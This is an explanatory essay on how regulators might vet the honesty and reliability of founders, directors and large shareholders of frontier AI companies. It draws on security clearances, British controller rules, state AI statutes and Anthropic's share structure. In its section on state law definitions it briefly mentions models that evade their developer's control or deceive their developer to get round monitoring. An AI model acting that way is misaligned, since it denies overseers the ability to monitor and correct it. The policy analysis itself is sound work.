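# How regulators could vet the integrity of people who control frontier AI systems

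## Why the people in charge of frontier AI might be vetted

In Britain, a bank generally cannot appoint a chief executive until the financial regulators have approved the candidate as honest, competent and financially sound. No authority in Britain, the United States or the European Union makes a comparable judgement about the chief executive of a company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The founders, directors and large shareholders of such a company can also take up and keep their positions without any general official inquiry into their honesty.

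Vetting is an organised inquiry that ends in a decision about whether to trust a person with a role. Governments have vetted people in other fields for decades. A security clearance is a government decision that a person may have access to classified information. Personnel reliability programmes continually check the health, behaviour and loyalty of people who handle nuclear weapons or materials. Banks' senior managers face a fit-and-proper test, the kind of approval described above. Whether any of this would work for frontier AI depends on what the leaders of frontier AI companies can do and which of their failings a regulator would look for.

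### What a controller can decide

Here, a controller is anyone who can decide what a frontier AI company does, whether through office, shares, votes or influence. This includes a founder who has left management but kept a block of voting shares, and a director whose vote can remove the chief executive.

Much of what these people control consists of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the first American state law on frontier AI, defines a weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how inputs become outputs. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the original company's monitoring or refusals.

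The same statute lists many of the decisions that companies make themselves. Every large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten matters. The company sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as potentially catastrophic. It picks the safeguards, judges whether they are adequate before release or heavy internal use, brings in outside evaluators, and protects unreleased weights against theft by outsiders and by its own people. The legislature required companies to describe these choices and follow what they had published, but let them decide what to choose. The list omits other large decisions, such as what to train next and which customers or governments get a new model first.

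Controllers also have much influence over what regulators learn. Reports of serious incidents start inside the company, and the company first decides which passages of its published documents to redact as trade secrets or security matters. In California, a large developer may set its own timetable for reporting the risks of models it uses internally, as long as it is reasonable, while in New York and Illinois the state agency must agree to the timetable.

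In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper on what personnel security could teach people who worry about rogue AI systems, Martin and Mercer (2025) define a human insider as someone who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They say insiders are dangerous because they have legitimate access, understand the organisation's security and may have authority over others. A chief executive has all three advantages to an unusual degree, and can replace the head of the security team that an engineer would have to get past to steal the model's weights.

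The main argument for vetting the people who control frontier AI systems is that most other safeguards operate inside a hierarchy those people head. This premise is also the part of the argument most open to challenge. An official judgement of a chief executive's character adds little if boards, co-founders and senior engineers can reliably stop a chief executive who acts wrongly, but it may add a lot if the chief executive can outvote or dismiss them. Companies differ in how much power the chief executive has, and a single share sale or boardroom dispute can change it.

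### Four questions that vetting runs together

Trustworthiness has several components, and a vetting process that assesses one well may be useless for another. Martin and Mercer use a common model that divides trustworthiness into benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. A slightly different division is more convenient for people who control frontier AI, because so much existing vetting developed around allegiance to a state.

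Security services are concerned with loyalty, meaning whether a person would pass secrets to a foreign state. An AI example would be a director who lets a foreign intelligence service copy unreleased model weights.

People with integrity are honest, and keep to rules and commitments even when breaking them would benefit them. A chief executive lacks integrity if they tell a regulator that the company has finished testing whether its model can help with biological weapons, knowing that staff cut the tests short to meet a launch date. A founder also lacks integrity if they secretly have a model trained to favour their own interests over those of its users. Either person could be loyal to their country, and might easily pass a counter-intelligence interview.

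Reliability concerns whether someone stays stable under pressure. Picture a founder in the week of a rival's surprise release, short of sleep and fighting off an investor revolt, who waives a safety review they had sincerely promised to hold. The founder deceived nobody when making the promise. Checks at the point of entry are poorly suited to this sort of failure, and perhaps to others: Martin and Mercer report that most known human insiders became active only after they had joined. (The ones nobody caught may of course look different.)

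Competence is the ability to do what the role demands. A leader can be loyal, honest and calm and still approve a release because they misread an evaluation, for instance by assuming that a safeguard that held up against requests in English would hold up in every language.

The same event can be evidence on more than one of these, which makes a vetting body's job harder. Suppose a company assures a regulator that a model is safe and it turns out not to be. The chief executive may have misunderstood the tests, signed the letter unread in a bad week, or lied. Martin and Mercer grade honesty similarly. Even saying untrue things in good faith lowers trust in a person somewhat, saying them knowingly lowers it more, and lying to manipulate others for one's own advantage lowers it most. An inquiry that cannot establish what the person knew will struggle to tell these cases apart.

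Broken promises are ambiguous in the same way. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from ARI, an American advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, accuses all three leading developers of retreating from their safety promises, or finding ways around them, within the past two years. Even if the accusation is right, it concerns companies and is weak evidence about the integrity of any particular person in them. A company may abandon a promise because its leaders never meant it, or because they made it before anyone knew what keeping it would involve. ARI's charge does support the point about control, since by its account no external standard prevented the companies from doing this.

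Any vetting process will sometimes be wrong, and when it rejects a trustworthy person, the error is called a false positive. If only a small share of a group will commit the misconduct in question (a low base rate), even a fairly accurate process can reject more trustworthy people than untrustworthy ones. Martin and Mercer write that many established practices in personnel security have only a limited basis in evidence.

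### What present law requires of individuals

The main frontier AI rules in the United States and the European Union regulate models, documents and the conduct of companies, but none of them tests an individual's character.

The three American state laws share a template. They apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and impose heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a comparison of the three by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the laws as a de facto national standard because frontier companies will operate in all three states.

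| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it regulates | Closest it comes to an individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Published frameworks, model reports, incident reports, company statements | Handling of staff complaints against officers and directors |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Largely the same, plus a disclosure statement | List of large owners |
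| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Largely the same, plus a disclosure statement and yearly independent audits | List of large owners; audit of senior staff's authority |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | In force | Model documentation and evaluation, risk management, incident reports | No test of leaders |
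| US Executive Order 14409 | Signed 2 June 2026 | Cyber capabilities of models, through voluntary access | No test of leaders |

New York comes closest to asking who is in charge. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments to the state's law on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments make a new office partly responsible for enforcement, inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The Assembly's text of the New York Legislature's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. In that statement, a privately held company must list everyone who beneficially owns 5 per cent or more of it, or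 did so in the previous five years.

The text gives the office no ground for rejecting a company because of who its owners are, though the requirement looks a little like a licence. The specific penalty for a missing or false statement is $1,000 a day. The list also leaves out some people with obvious influence. The threshold rises from 5 per cent to 50 for a publicly traded company, so a founder with a fifth of the shares would be listed while the company was private but not after a flotation. A chief executive who owns no shares is never listed. The office can decide what further information the statement must contain, so it could presumably ask more about the people named, but it would probably need new legislation to reject them.

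Illinois copied the owner list and added an audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an outside auditor with no financial interest in the company to assess its internal controls every year, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the rules. The audit shows a regulator whether somebody senior has the job and the authority to do it. The wording does not cover whether that person is honest or whether the chief executive routinely overrules them, though a good auditor might notice the overruling.

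The three state laws address dishonesty directly in one provision, which forbids a developer to make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk. They excuse a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. To apply that exception, a court would have to ask what somebody in the company knew and believed, which is close to assessing that person's integrity. But it would do so only after an alleged violation, and a large developer would face a fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue.

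The definitions show even more clearly that legislators had other dangers in mind. In all three states, "catastrophic risk" covers a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, a model that evades its developer's or user's control, and a model that carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". Read literally, the last category would exclude a cyberattack that a chief executive ordered and supervised. Theft of weights counts as a reportable incident only if the access was unauthorised and someone was hurt or killed, and a controller can usually authorise access. Reportable incidents can also include a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, but not an executive deceiving the board. Ordinary criminal and company law would still apply to such people, but the frontier AI statutes add little to it.

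The California and Illinois laws account for the possibility of a bad leader in one provision. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers or breaches of the law, and must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. However, they need not share a report with any officer or director accused in it. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

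The EU's AI Act also puts its duties on companies. Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law* describes these duties as risk-governance obligations for model developers. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the weights, but these obligations don't include having their directors approved.

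The main federal instrument in the United States is Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs the head of the National Security Agency to decide, using classified tests of cyber capability, which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing or preclearance of models. It mentions insider risk, but as one of the protections that should apply when the government has access to a company's model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing, points out that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part.

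In practice the government has acted more forcefully than the order suggests, though still against models rather than people. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) recounts how it used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026. De Mooy also reports that the White House intended to keep its review framework secret, and that roughly 100 organisations had early access to models under unpublished criteria. Officials may well consider who runs an organisation when choosing which ones get access. If they do, that is a form of vetting, and the people affected cannot know what counted against them.

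Some controllers face official scrutiny for other reasons. An American company that takes on classified work generally has to get certain senior managers cleared, and investment-screening laws let governments block some purchases of technology companies, chiefly by foreign buyers. A contract or a sale triggers these checks, which mainly concern national security. A domestic founder who sells no shares and does no classified work would face neither, even with a long record of misleading business partners.

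## Who would have to be vetted

A vetting law would have to define whom it covers by more than job title, because others besides the chief executive and directors may have control over a frontier AI company. Founders may hold shares with extra votes, which let them choose directors long after they have sold most of their stake. A large investor may have votes, a board seat, or only the influence that comes from funding the company. A parent company can usually replace its subsidiary's whole board.

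A few employees matter because of their access to the systems, rather than the power to give orders that controllers have. An engineer who can copy the model weights or disable the safeguards may have no say in what the company does, and so isn't a controller, but could do great damage in an afternoon.

### Key managers in American industrial security

American companies that work with classified information need a facility clearance, a government decision that the company may have access to that information. Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions, and its section *§ 117.7 Procedures* requires three officials to always hold personal clearances at the same level as the company's clearance. They are the senior management official, who is accountable for the company's operations and is usually the chief executive; the facility security officer; and the person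 who runs the programme against insider threats.

The company must also list its other "key management personnel", and the supervising agency has to agree to the list. The list covers majority owners and any official with "direct or indirect authority to influence or decide issues" affecting management. The authority criterion sets no minimum shareholding, so a person with a small stake can meet it.

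For each of these other people, the agency can either require a clearance or let the board exclude the person from classified information. To exclude someone, the board must affirm that the person will not have access to classified information and is not in a position to harm the company's work on classified contracts. A similar Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule, reprinted by FindLaw, lists officers, directors, partners, regents and trustees among the people a company must clear or exclude.

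These rules are meant to protect secrets. The eCFR's *§ 117.3 Acronyms and Definitions* defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". A founder whom the board has excluded from such access can therefore still decide which unclassified models to train and release.

The eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires "a record of integrity and lawful conduct" of the company rather than of each manager. A company cannot apply on its own initiative; an agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it. If the company later fails to comply, the government can revoke the clearance or suspend it, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts while its other business continues. The board can temporarily exclude a new chief executive while the clearance is pending, as long as a cleared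 employee takes over the security duties.

### Ownership and roles in British financial law

British financial law covers the whole business and uses numbers. Section 181 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, headed *Acquiring control* in its 2011 text, lists three ways to become a controller of a regulated firm:

- holding 10 per cent or more of its shares
- holding 10 per cent or more of its voting power
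- holding any shares or votes that give significant influence over its management.

The test also counts holdings in a parent company, so for Google DeepMind it would cover anyone with a tenth of the votes in its parent, Alphabet. Outside banking, the Gambling Commission's *Change of corporate control* uses the same test for companies with gambling licences.

Anyone who intends to acquire control must tell the regulator first. Failing to do so is a crime under *Offences under this Part*, another section of the Act. The regulator can approve the acquisition with conditions, according to *Prudential assessment of acquisitions and increases in control*, guidance from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. Investors can't avoid the threshold by splitting a stake among allies, because the holdings of people who act in concert count together under guidance in the 2014 text of the PRA Rulebook,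 from the Bank of England's banking regulator. Three allies with 4 per cent each would count as holding 12 per cent.

The thresholds also vary with risk. In the 2015 text of the PRA Rulebook, the threshold rises to 33 per cent for firms with only a limited permission, such as shops that arrange credit for their customers.

Alongside the ownership test, the regulators keep a list of "senior management functions", jobs that nobody may take up without their approval. For a bank, these include the chief executive, the finance chief and other executive directors, the chairs of the board and its main committees, and the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit. An ordinary non-executive director who does not chair the board or a main committee generally needs no prior approval, but the bank itself must check them.

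### Anthropic as a test case

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and had to publish who controls it. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special shares, neither of which gives a right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, uses one to elect and remove a majority of the directors. Founder LLC, a company owned by seven co-founders, holds the other, which carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

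Any four of the seven co-founders can decide how Founder LLC votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Yet each owns only about 240 million ordinary shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*), which is less than 2 per cent of the company. The largest outside holders are Amazon, with 14.6 per cent, and Google, with 13.4 per cent, and none of their shares carries a vote (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*).

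The table applies both countries' rules to Anthropic as if it held a facility clearance in the United States and were a bank in Britain. Several entries are judgements that a lawyer could dispute.

| Person or body | Source of power | American key-manager rule | British financial law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Office, board seat, one of seven votes in Founder LLC | Must hold a clearance, if he is the senior management official | Covered by role and by votes |
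| The other six members of Founder LLC | Joint control of 50.1% of most votes | Covered: clearance or exclusion | Probably covered by votes |
| Trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Choice of most directors | Probably covered: clearance or exclusion | Trust covered through significant influence; individual trustees less clear |
| Directors outside management | Votes on the board | Covered: clearance or exclusion | Covered by role only if they chair the board or a main committee |
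| Amazon and Google | Large non-voting stakes; supply of computing | Probably not covered | Covered by shares |
| Benjamin Mann, co-founder outside Founder LLC | Whatever his post and standing give him | Depends on his authority | Covered only if he holds a listed role |
| Engineers who can copy weights | Technical access | Not covered as managers | Not covered by either test |

The seven co-founders show why a rule has to count votes as well as shares. None of them holds close to a tenth of the shares. But Founder LLC has a majority of the votes, so a British regulator would probably treat it as a parent company, and each co-founder has one of its seven votes, or about 14 per cent. The rule on acting in concert might well cover them too. New York's disclosure list would work less well. At its 50 per cent threshold for publicly traded companies, it would leave out Amazon and Google, and would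 include Founder LLC only if officials treated votes as ownership.

American officials would have a different problem with the co-founders. To exclude a co-founder from access to classified information, the board would have to affirm that the person could not harm the company's handling of classified contracts. The board would find that hard to affirm because a co-founder needs only three colleagues to outvote every other shareholder, although the trust's power over the board partly offsets this influence.

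Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but their contracts give them leverage over it. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon, whether or not it uses the computing. Customers who bought through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft provided about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warns in its filing of conflicts of interest with all three. The British test would cover Amazon and Google because they own shares, but it would not cover a supplier with the same contracts and no shares, which would have much of the same leverage.

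Mann's position shows that being a founder is not a reliable sign of control. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the prospectus says he is "often referred to as a co-founder", but he has no part in Founder LLC's vote. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the news site TNW it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

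Control can also change hands without anyone buying stock. If a majority of the seven cannot agree, Founder LLC's share of the vote follows the split among public shareholders, and it disappears once fewer than three of them have remained members for 90 days. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders will largely run the company for as long as they stay, and can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. He thinks the trust will be in charge after enough founders leave. A regulator who vetted only the people in charge on the day of the flotation would eventually miss those who had gained control since, so a rule would need to require companies to report such changes.

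### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals from 2026 would vet people in AI companies, mostly according to what they can access. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, focuses on foreign employees of American developers. Export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, and Khawam and Schnabel want companies to manage that risk without shutting foreign researchers out.

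The depth of the check would depend on the employee's access. Most employees would need only a check of their status and of official lists. Those who query unreleased models, or test whether models can help with weapons or hacking, would answer questions about their travel, contacts and business ties in certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would fill out a detailed questionnaire, be assessed against criteria adapted from security clearances, and undergo continuous vetting, which means automated record checks that continue after approval.

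Khawam and Schnabel report two similar plans. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by "assisting with personnel vetting." Agencies could then check a person against intelligence that they would never show an employer, and pass on only a recommendation. The Security Level 5 Task Force has proposed a standard that also combines graduated vetting with monitoring and access controls. Security level 5, or SL5, means protection that can withstand the best-funded state spies.

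*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a broader agenda from the security company Irregular and the think tank RAND, includes government-backed checks for staff in sensitive roles. It proposes adapting the government's clearance investigations for AI companies, though it acknowledges that some elements may not suit unclassified work. According to the paper, these investigations examine finances, foreign contacts and travel, substance use, patterns of mental health treatment, employment history and social media, and may include a polygraph. Ordinary commercial checks typically cover only criminal records and past employment.

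The experts who ranked the agenda's ideas gave this one lukewarm support. Fourteen people at a workshop rated proposals for importance from 1 to 5, and seven others estimated the effort each would take. The researchers converted the importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, then calculated

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Background checks came eleventh on this measure, or tenth when the researchers merged some related ideas. They scored 0.48, against 2.29 for the leader, a public collection of security resources. They also missed the top ten for importance, averaging 24.2 against 46.9 for a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage. Only the highest rating converts to 100, so an average of 24.2 means that between 16 and 31 per cent of the people who rated background checks gave them that rating. The raters disagreed about background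 checks more than about the typical proposal. The researchers recruited the panel through professional networks and targeted invitations, and it was so small that one or two different members could have changed the ranking.

Some AI companies already vet staff or restrict their access without waiting for regulators. Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, and says it vets personnel strictly (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, drawing on Financial Times reporting). OpenAI has hired from the CIA. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need prior approval to visit the building where its most advanced AI team works.

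### Theft by staff and misuse by leaders

Most of these measures are meant to stop employees from stealing or leaking. Gekker and colleagues support their proposal with the cases of North Korean operatives who took remote jobs under stolen identities and a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. They discuss company leaders only as people who should support a culture of security.

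Some of this work does cover misuse. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) define insider threats as employees or contractors with privileged access who may misuse, steal or maliciously alter internal models. The definition covers catastrophic misuse, such as developing a biological weapon. A chief executive is usually an employee and could fit it. But the researchers want companies to report evidence about vetting procedures, security violations, the number of people with access, and monitoring, all of which shows how well a company supervises its staff.

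Suppose an engineer copies a model's weights to a private drive. The monitoring system flags the transfer, and the security team stops it. Now suppose the chief executive tells the board that a business partner will receive only a weaker model, then orders the security team to send the partner these weights. The logs show the transfer as authorised, and the people who read them work for the chief executive. An investigation of debts and foreign contacts might have revealed a motive for the engineer's theft, but it might not reveal the chief executive's dishonesty towards the board.

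Sorting people only by access can reverse the priorities. A chief executive who never logs in to the company's training systems might get the lightest check, while the engineer who carries out the chief executive's orders gets the heaviest. Vetting engineers may still restrain leaders somewhat, because leaders need someone to carry out a bad order and an honest engineer may refuse. That restraint weakens as companies hand more of their technical work to AI agents.

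Checking leaders for foreign ties and money troubles also has some value. A foreign intelligence service can recruit or blackmail a director as well as a programmer, and a director may have more to offer.

So a rule for controllers could borrow graduated checks but grade people by the decisions they can make, alone or with a few allies. The heaviest check would go to anyone who can order a release, move the weights, remove a safeguard or dismiss the people who object. The American definition of authority is the better starting point for finding these people, because it covers power that doesn't come from owning a large stake. Unlike the American definition, the British rules set clear percentages, add allied holdings together and require notice before control changes hands. Ten per cent of the votes seems a sensible trigger for full vetting. For non-voting shares, a lighter inquiry into the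 owner's contracts and conflicts of interest might be enough.

The American practice of exclusion would transfer only in part. A board could keep an investor's representatives away from unreleased models and safety decisions, and a founder who has left management could hand over their votes to someone else, for instance through a voting trust. A working chief executive could not be excluded in these ways, because the job requires authority over models and safeguards, so someone would have to judge whether that person is fit to hold it.

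At Anthropic, that judgement would cover the seven co-founders, the four current trustees, the outside directors and a few senior managers, perhaps twenty to thirty people in all. Engineers who can access the model weights would add to that number, but the existing proposals suit them better.

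## How security clearances and nuclear reliability programmes judge a person

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the American government's background checks. In *An Update on DOD’s Struggling Background Check System*, its then acting director told Congress that the agency had carried out 142,800 investigations for Top Secret clearances and 426,400 for Secret ones in the 2025 fiscal year (Overbaugh, 2026). The government publishes its criteria for clearances and for its nuclear reliability programmes, so readers can work out roughly how an AI founder would fare.

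### From sponsorship to decision

People, like companies, need a sponsor before they can apply for a clearance. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at RAND, advises applicants to take any questions to their organisation's security office, which for a chief executive would mean asking subordinates.

The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire, which includes questions about drug use. DCSA is replacing this form, and in late February 2026 it gave the new version to 2,500 people due for a five-yearly update, according to the minutes of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where officials and contractors discuss industrial security.

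Investigators compare the answers with police, court, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours. Some agencies add a polygraph test. The file then goes to an adjudicator, a trained official who decides the case, usually without having met the applicant.

If the adjudicator is inclined to refuse a contractor's employee a clearance, the government must explain why in a statement of reasons, which lawyers at the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals check before it is issued. The office's director told NISPPAC in March 2026 that its lawyers had reviewed 1,024 of these statements over the past year and rejected 90, about one in eleven, as factually or legally wrong. He also said that 98 per cent of all applications and reinvestigations end favourably.

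Holding a clearance therefore sets a person apart from very few other applicants. The share of all people who are unsuitable could be higher than 2 per cent, because employers tend not to sponsor somebody who will obviously fail, and some applicants withdraw when they run into trouble.

### The thirteen guidelines

Every federal agency uses the same criteria, which the Director of National Intelligence issues as Security Executive Agent in Directive 4. The *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017) cover thirteen subjects: allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology.

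Each guideline explains a concern, then lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may mitigate the concern. Under finances, for example, a history of unpaid debts may disqualify someone. The debts count for less if the person lost a job or fell ill and then dealt with the creditors responsibly. Unexplained wealth is also a concern, because somebody may be paying the person for secrets, but a founder who got rich by selling shares can easily explain the money.

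The adjudicator then considers the "whole person", using nine factors: how serious the conduct was, the circumstances, how often and how recently it happened, the person's age at the time, whether they acted voluntarily, whether they have changed, why they did it, whether somebody could use it to put pressure on them, and how likely they are to do it again. The factors carry no weights and produce no score. The directive calls the result an "overall common sense judgment", which leaves room for two conscientious adjudicators to disagree. One serious problem or a pattern of small ones can be enough for a refusal.

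Adjudicators may grant a clearance only if doing so is clearly consistent with the country's interests, and "any doubt shall be resolved in favor of the national security." Doubt therefore counts against the applicant, unlike in a criminal trial, where it helps the accused. Adjudicators evidently don't treat every blemish as a doubt, since 98 per cent of cases end favourably. Rejecting an applicant also does little harm in most cases, because another engineer can usually do the work. The rule might exclude a large share of AI company founders if it were applied strictly, since their careers tend to include lawsuits and embittered former colleagues.

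Adjudicators can also approve someone with a warning, or on conditions such as extra monitoring, restricted access or regular financial statements. They can waive a serious problem if the benefit of clearing the person clearly outweighs the concern. A regulator of AI companies would probably need these options short of refusal even more, because removing a founder can itself do damage.

### An invented founder's case

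A hypothetical founder, a 38-year-old American citizen, runs a frontier AI company. An agency wants the company for a classified project and sponsors her for a Top Secret clearance. A Gulf state's investment fund owns 12 per cent of the company. She speaks to the fund's representative every week and has stayed at his house. She has taken LSD six times, most recently three years ago, and deliberately left this out when the clearance questionnaire asked about it.

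The table shows how the guidelines would probably apply, with some variations. The results are estimates, since an adjudicator would weigh everything together.

| Fact | Why it counts against her | What could mitigate it | Probable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf fund's stake and her friendship with its representative | Risk of foreign pressure or inducement; possible conflict over protecting technology | Low-risk country; deep ties to the United States; prompt reporting of contacts | Mitigated, perhaps with conditions |
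| LSD, six times, last used three years ago | Illegal drug use | Time passed; abstinence; signed promise not to use drugs again | Mitigated |
| Variation: she still takes LSD | Current illegal drug use | Nothing while it continues; no waiver available | Refused |
| Omission, corrected before anyone raises it | Deliberate concealment on a security form | Prompt, good-faith correction | Probably mitigated |
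| Omission, admitted only when an investigator asks | Same | Little, since she waited until confronted and the form is recent | Could go either way |
| Omission, followed by a denial to the investigator | Concealment and a false answer in the inquiry itself | Very little | Refused |

Foreign investment alone does not disqualify her. The adjudicator has to decide whether the relationship gives somebody a hold over her, which depends on details such as whether the company could survive if the fund withdrew. The mitigating condition for routine or minor foreign financial interests would fit a 12 per cent stake poorly. The issue would also come up in the company's own clearance, because the company has to report foreign ownership, control and influence on a separate form. Contractors complained to NISPPAC that the question on that form about agreements with foreign persons takes months of internal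 work to answer.

Continuing drug use is the only absolute bar to a clearance. A statute forbids agencies to clear anyone who is an "unlawful user of a controlled substance" or an addict. The directive sets no minimum period after which someone who has stopped no longer counts as a user, though three years would very probably be enough. Other statutory bars cover people who were dishonourably discharged from the armed forces, were ruled mentally incompetent, or served at least a year of a prison sentence. These bars apply only to the most restricted information, and agencies can waive them.

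So leaving out the LSD puts her clearance at greater risk than either the drug use or the Gulf fund. Refusing to give investigators full and truthful answers will "normally result" in denial of a clearance. The adjudicator could excuse her if a lawyer advising her on the clearance process told her to omit the LSD, and she disclosed everything once she learned that she had to.

A regulator of AI companies could copy this part of the process even if it considered LSD use irrelevant. Questions with checkable answers give officials fresh evidence of a person's honesty, so they need not rely entirely on old allegations. This evidence is limited, because an applicant with good lawyers knows that investigators will check the form. Someone who fills it in scrupulously may still mislead people who cannot check what they are told.

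### Lies told to a board or a regulator

Now suppose instead that the founder's form is accurate, but that two years ago she lied to her board by saying the company had finished testing whether a model could help with biological weapons. Later she told a state regulator the same thing.

The guideline on personal conduct fairly plainly covers the lie to the regulator, because it includes deliberately giving false or misleading information to an employer, an investigator or another "official government representative." The lie to the board probably counts too, since a board that can dismiss its chief executive is close enough to an employer. The same lie would fit the wording less well if it came from a founder who has left management and uses super-voting shares to choose the directors, because that founder has no employer in the usual sense.

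Lies to other audiences are harder to fit into the list. Lying to investors could count as a deceptive financial practice or a crime, but staff, customers and the public are not on the list. An adjudicator could still use a catch-all condition covering "a pattern of dishonesty or rule violations", but only as part of an assessment that the person may not properly safeguard classified or sensitive information. Somebody can keep secrets well and still lie habitually about product safety, and a talent for concealment may help with both.

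The guideline treats broken promises similarly. It covers breaches of a written or recorded commitment that someone made to an employer as a condition of employment, so a chief executive's public pledge to delay a dangerous model would usually fall outside it.

The guideline on psychological conditions mentions manipulative, deceitful and exploitative behaviour and chronic lying. It does not require a formal diagnosis, but the behaviour must suggest an emotional, mental or personality condition, and adjudicators should consult a mental health professional. Treating honesty as a medical question seems unwise when the person may have lied for ordinary commercial reasons.

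Much of the directive is about coercion. It treats a secret affair or a hidden debt as dangerous partly because a foreign spy could exploit it, and the danger shrinks once the person has told everyone who matters. This reasoning can be misleading about a founder's integrity, because a founder who openly breaks commitments and dares the board to object is hard to blackmail.

The clearance rules list unauthorised release of a company's proprietary information as a concern under both personal conduct and the handling of protected information. An engineer who gave a reporter documents exposing the founder's lie could therefore have a more obvious problem at a clearance hearing than the founder, at least if no law protected the disclosure.

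The larger obstacle is the investigation. The criteria would cover a good deal of dishonesty in business if evidence of it reached the adjudicator, but investigators mostly do not look where that evidence would be. They can find arrests, debts and divorces in records, and a neighbour may tell them about heavy drinking, but they would not normally read board minutes or compare a safety report with the test results behind it.

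ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with security clearances, describes a provision in the Intelligence Authorization Act for an "AI Security Playbook" that covers model weights, insider threats and clearance decisions. Its article argues that securing advanced AI requires the same tools that already protect classified programmes. This argument applies better to theft by engineers than to deception by a chief executive.

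### Continuous vetting and the arrival of AI

Agencies used to reinvestigate people with clearances every five or ten years. Continuous vetting, which alerts officials to new information as it turns up, has replaced much of this. The Department of Energy told NISPPAC that it now reinvestigates somebody only after such an alert. DCSA is also enrolling contractors in Rap Back, an FBI service that uses fingerprints on file to report later arrests, starting with people who have had fingerprints on file since May 2018.

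The system is expanding beyond people with access to secrets. Overbaugh told Congress that it will also monitor federal employees in ordinary posts who "could still cause damage through misconduct." That concern is much closer to the reason for vetting people who control frontier AI than protecting secrets is. But automated checks find only what someone has recorded, so they produce no alert when a person misleads a board.

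There is little evidence that continuous vetting works. In 2017 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the intelligence director's office develop ways to measure the system's performance. The office agreed, but put the work off until it had finished setting up the system. By March 2021 it had enrolled about three-quarters of the eligible people without assessing the results. In a later GAO survey, agencies called continuous vetting valuable, and one credited it with reducing risk. These opinions don't show how many dangerous people the checks caught or how many harmless ones they flagged. Contractors were still asking for data in September 2026. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) was gathering more information on how it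 manages and resolves alerts.

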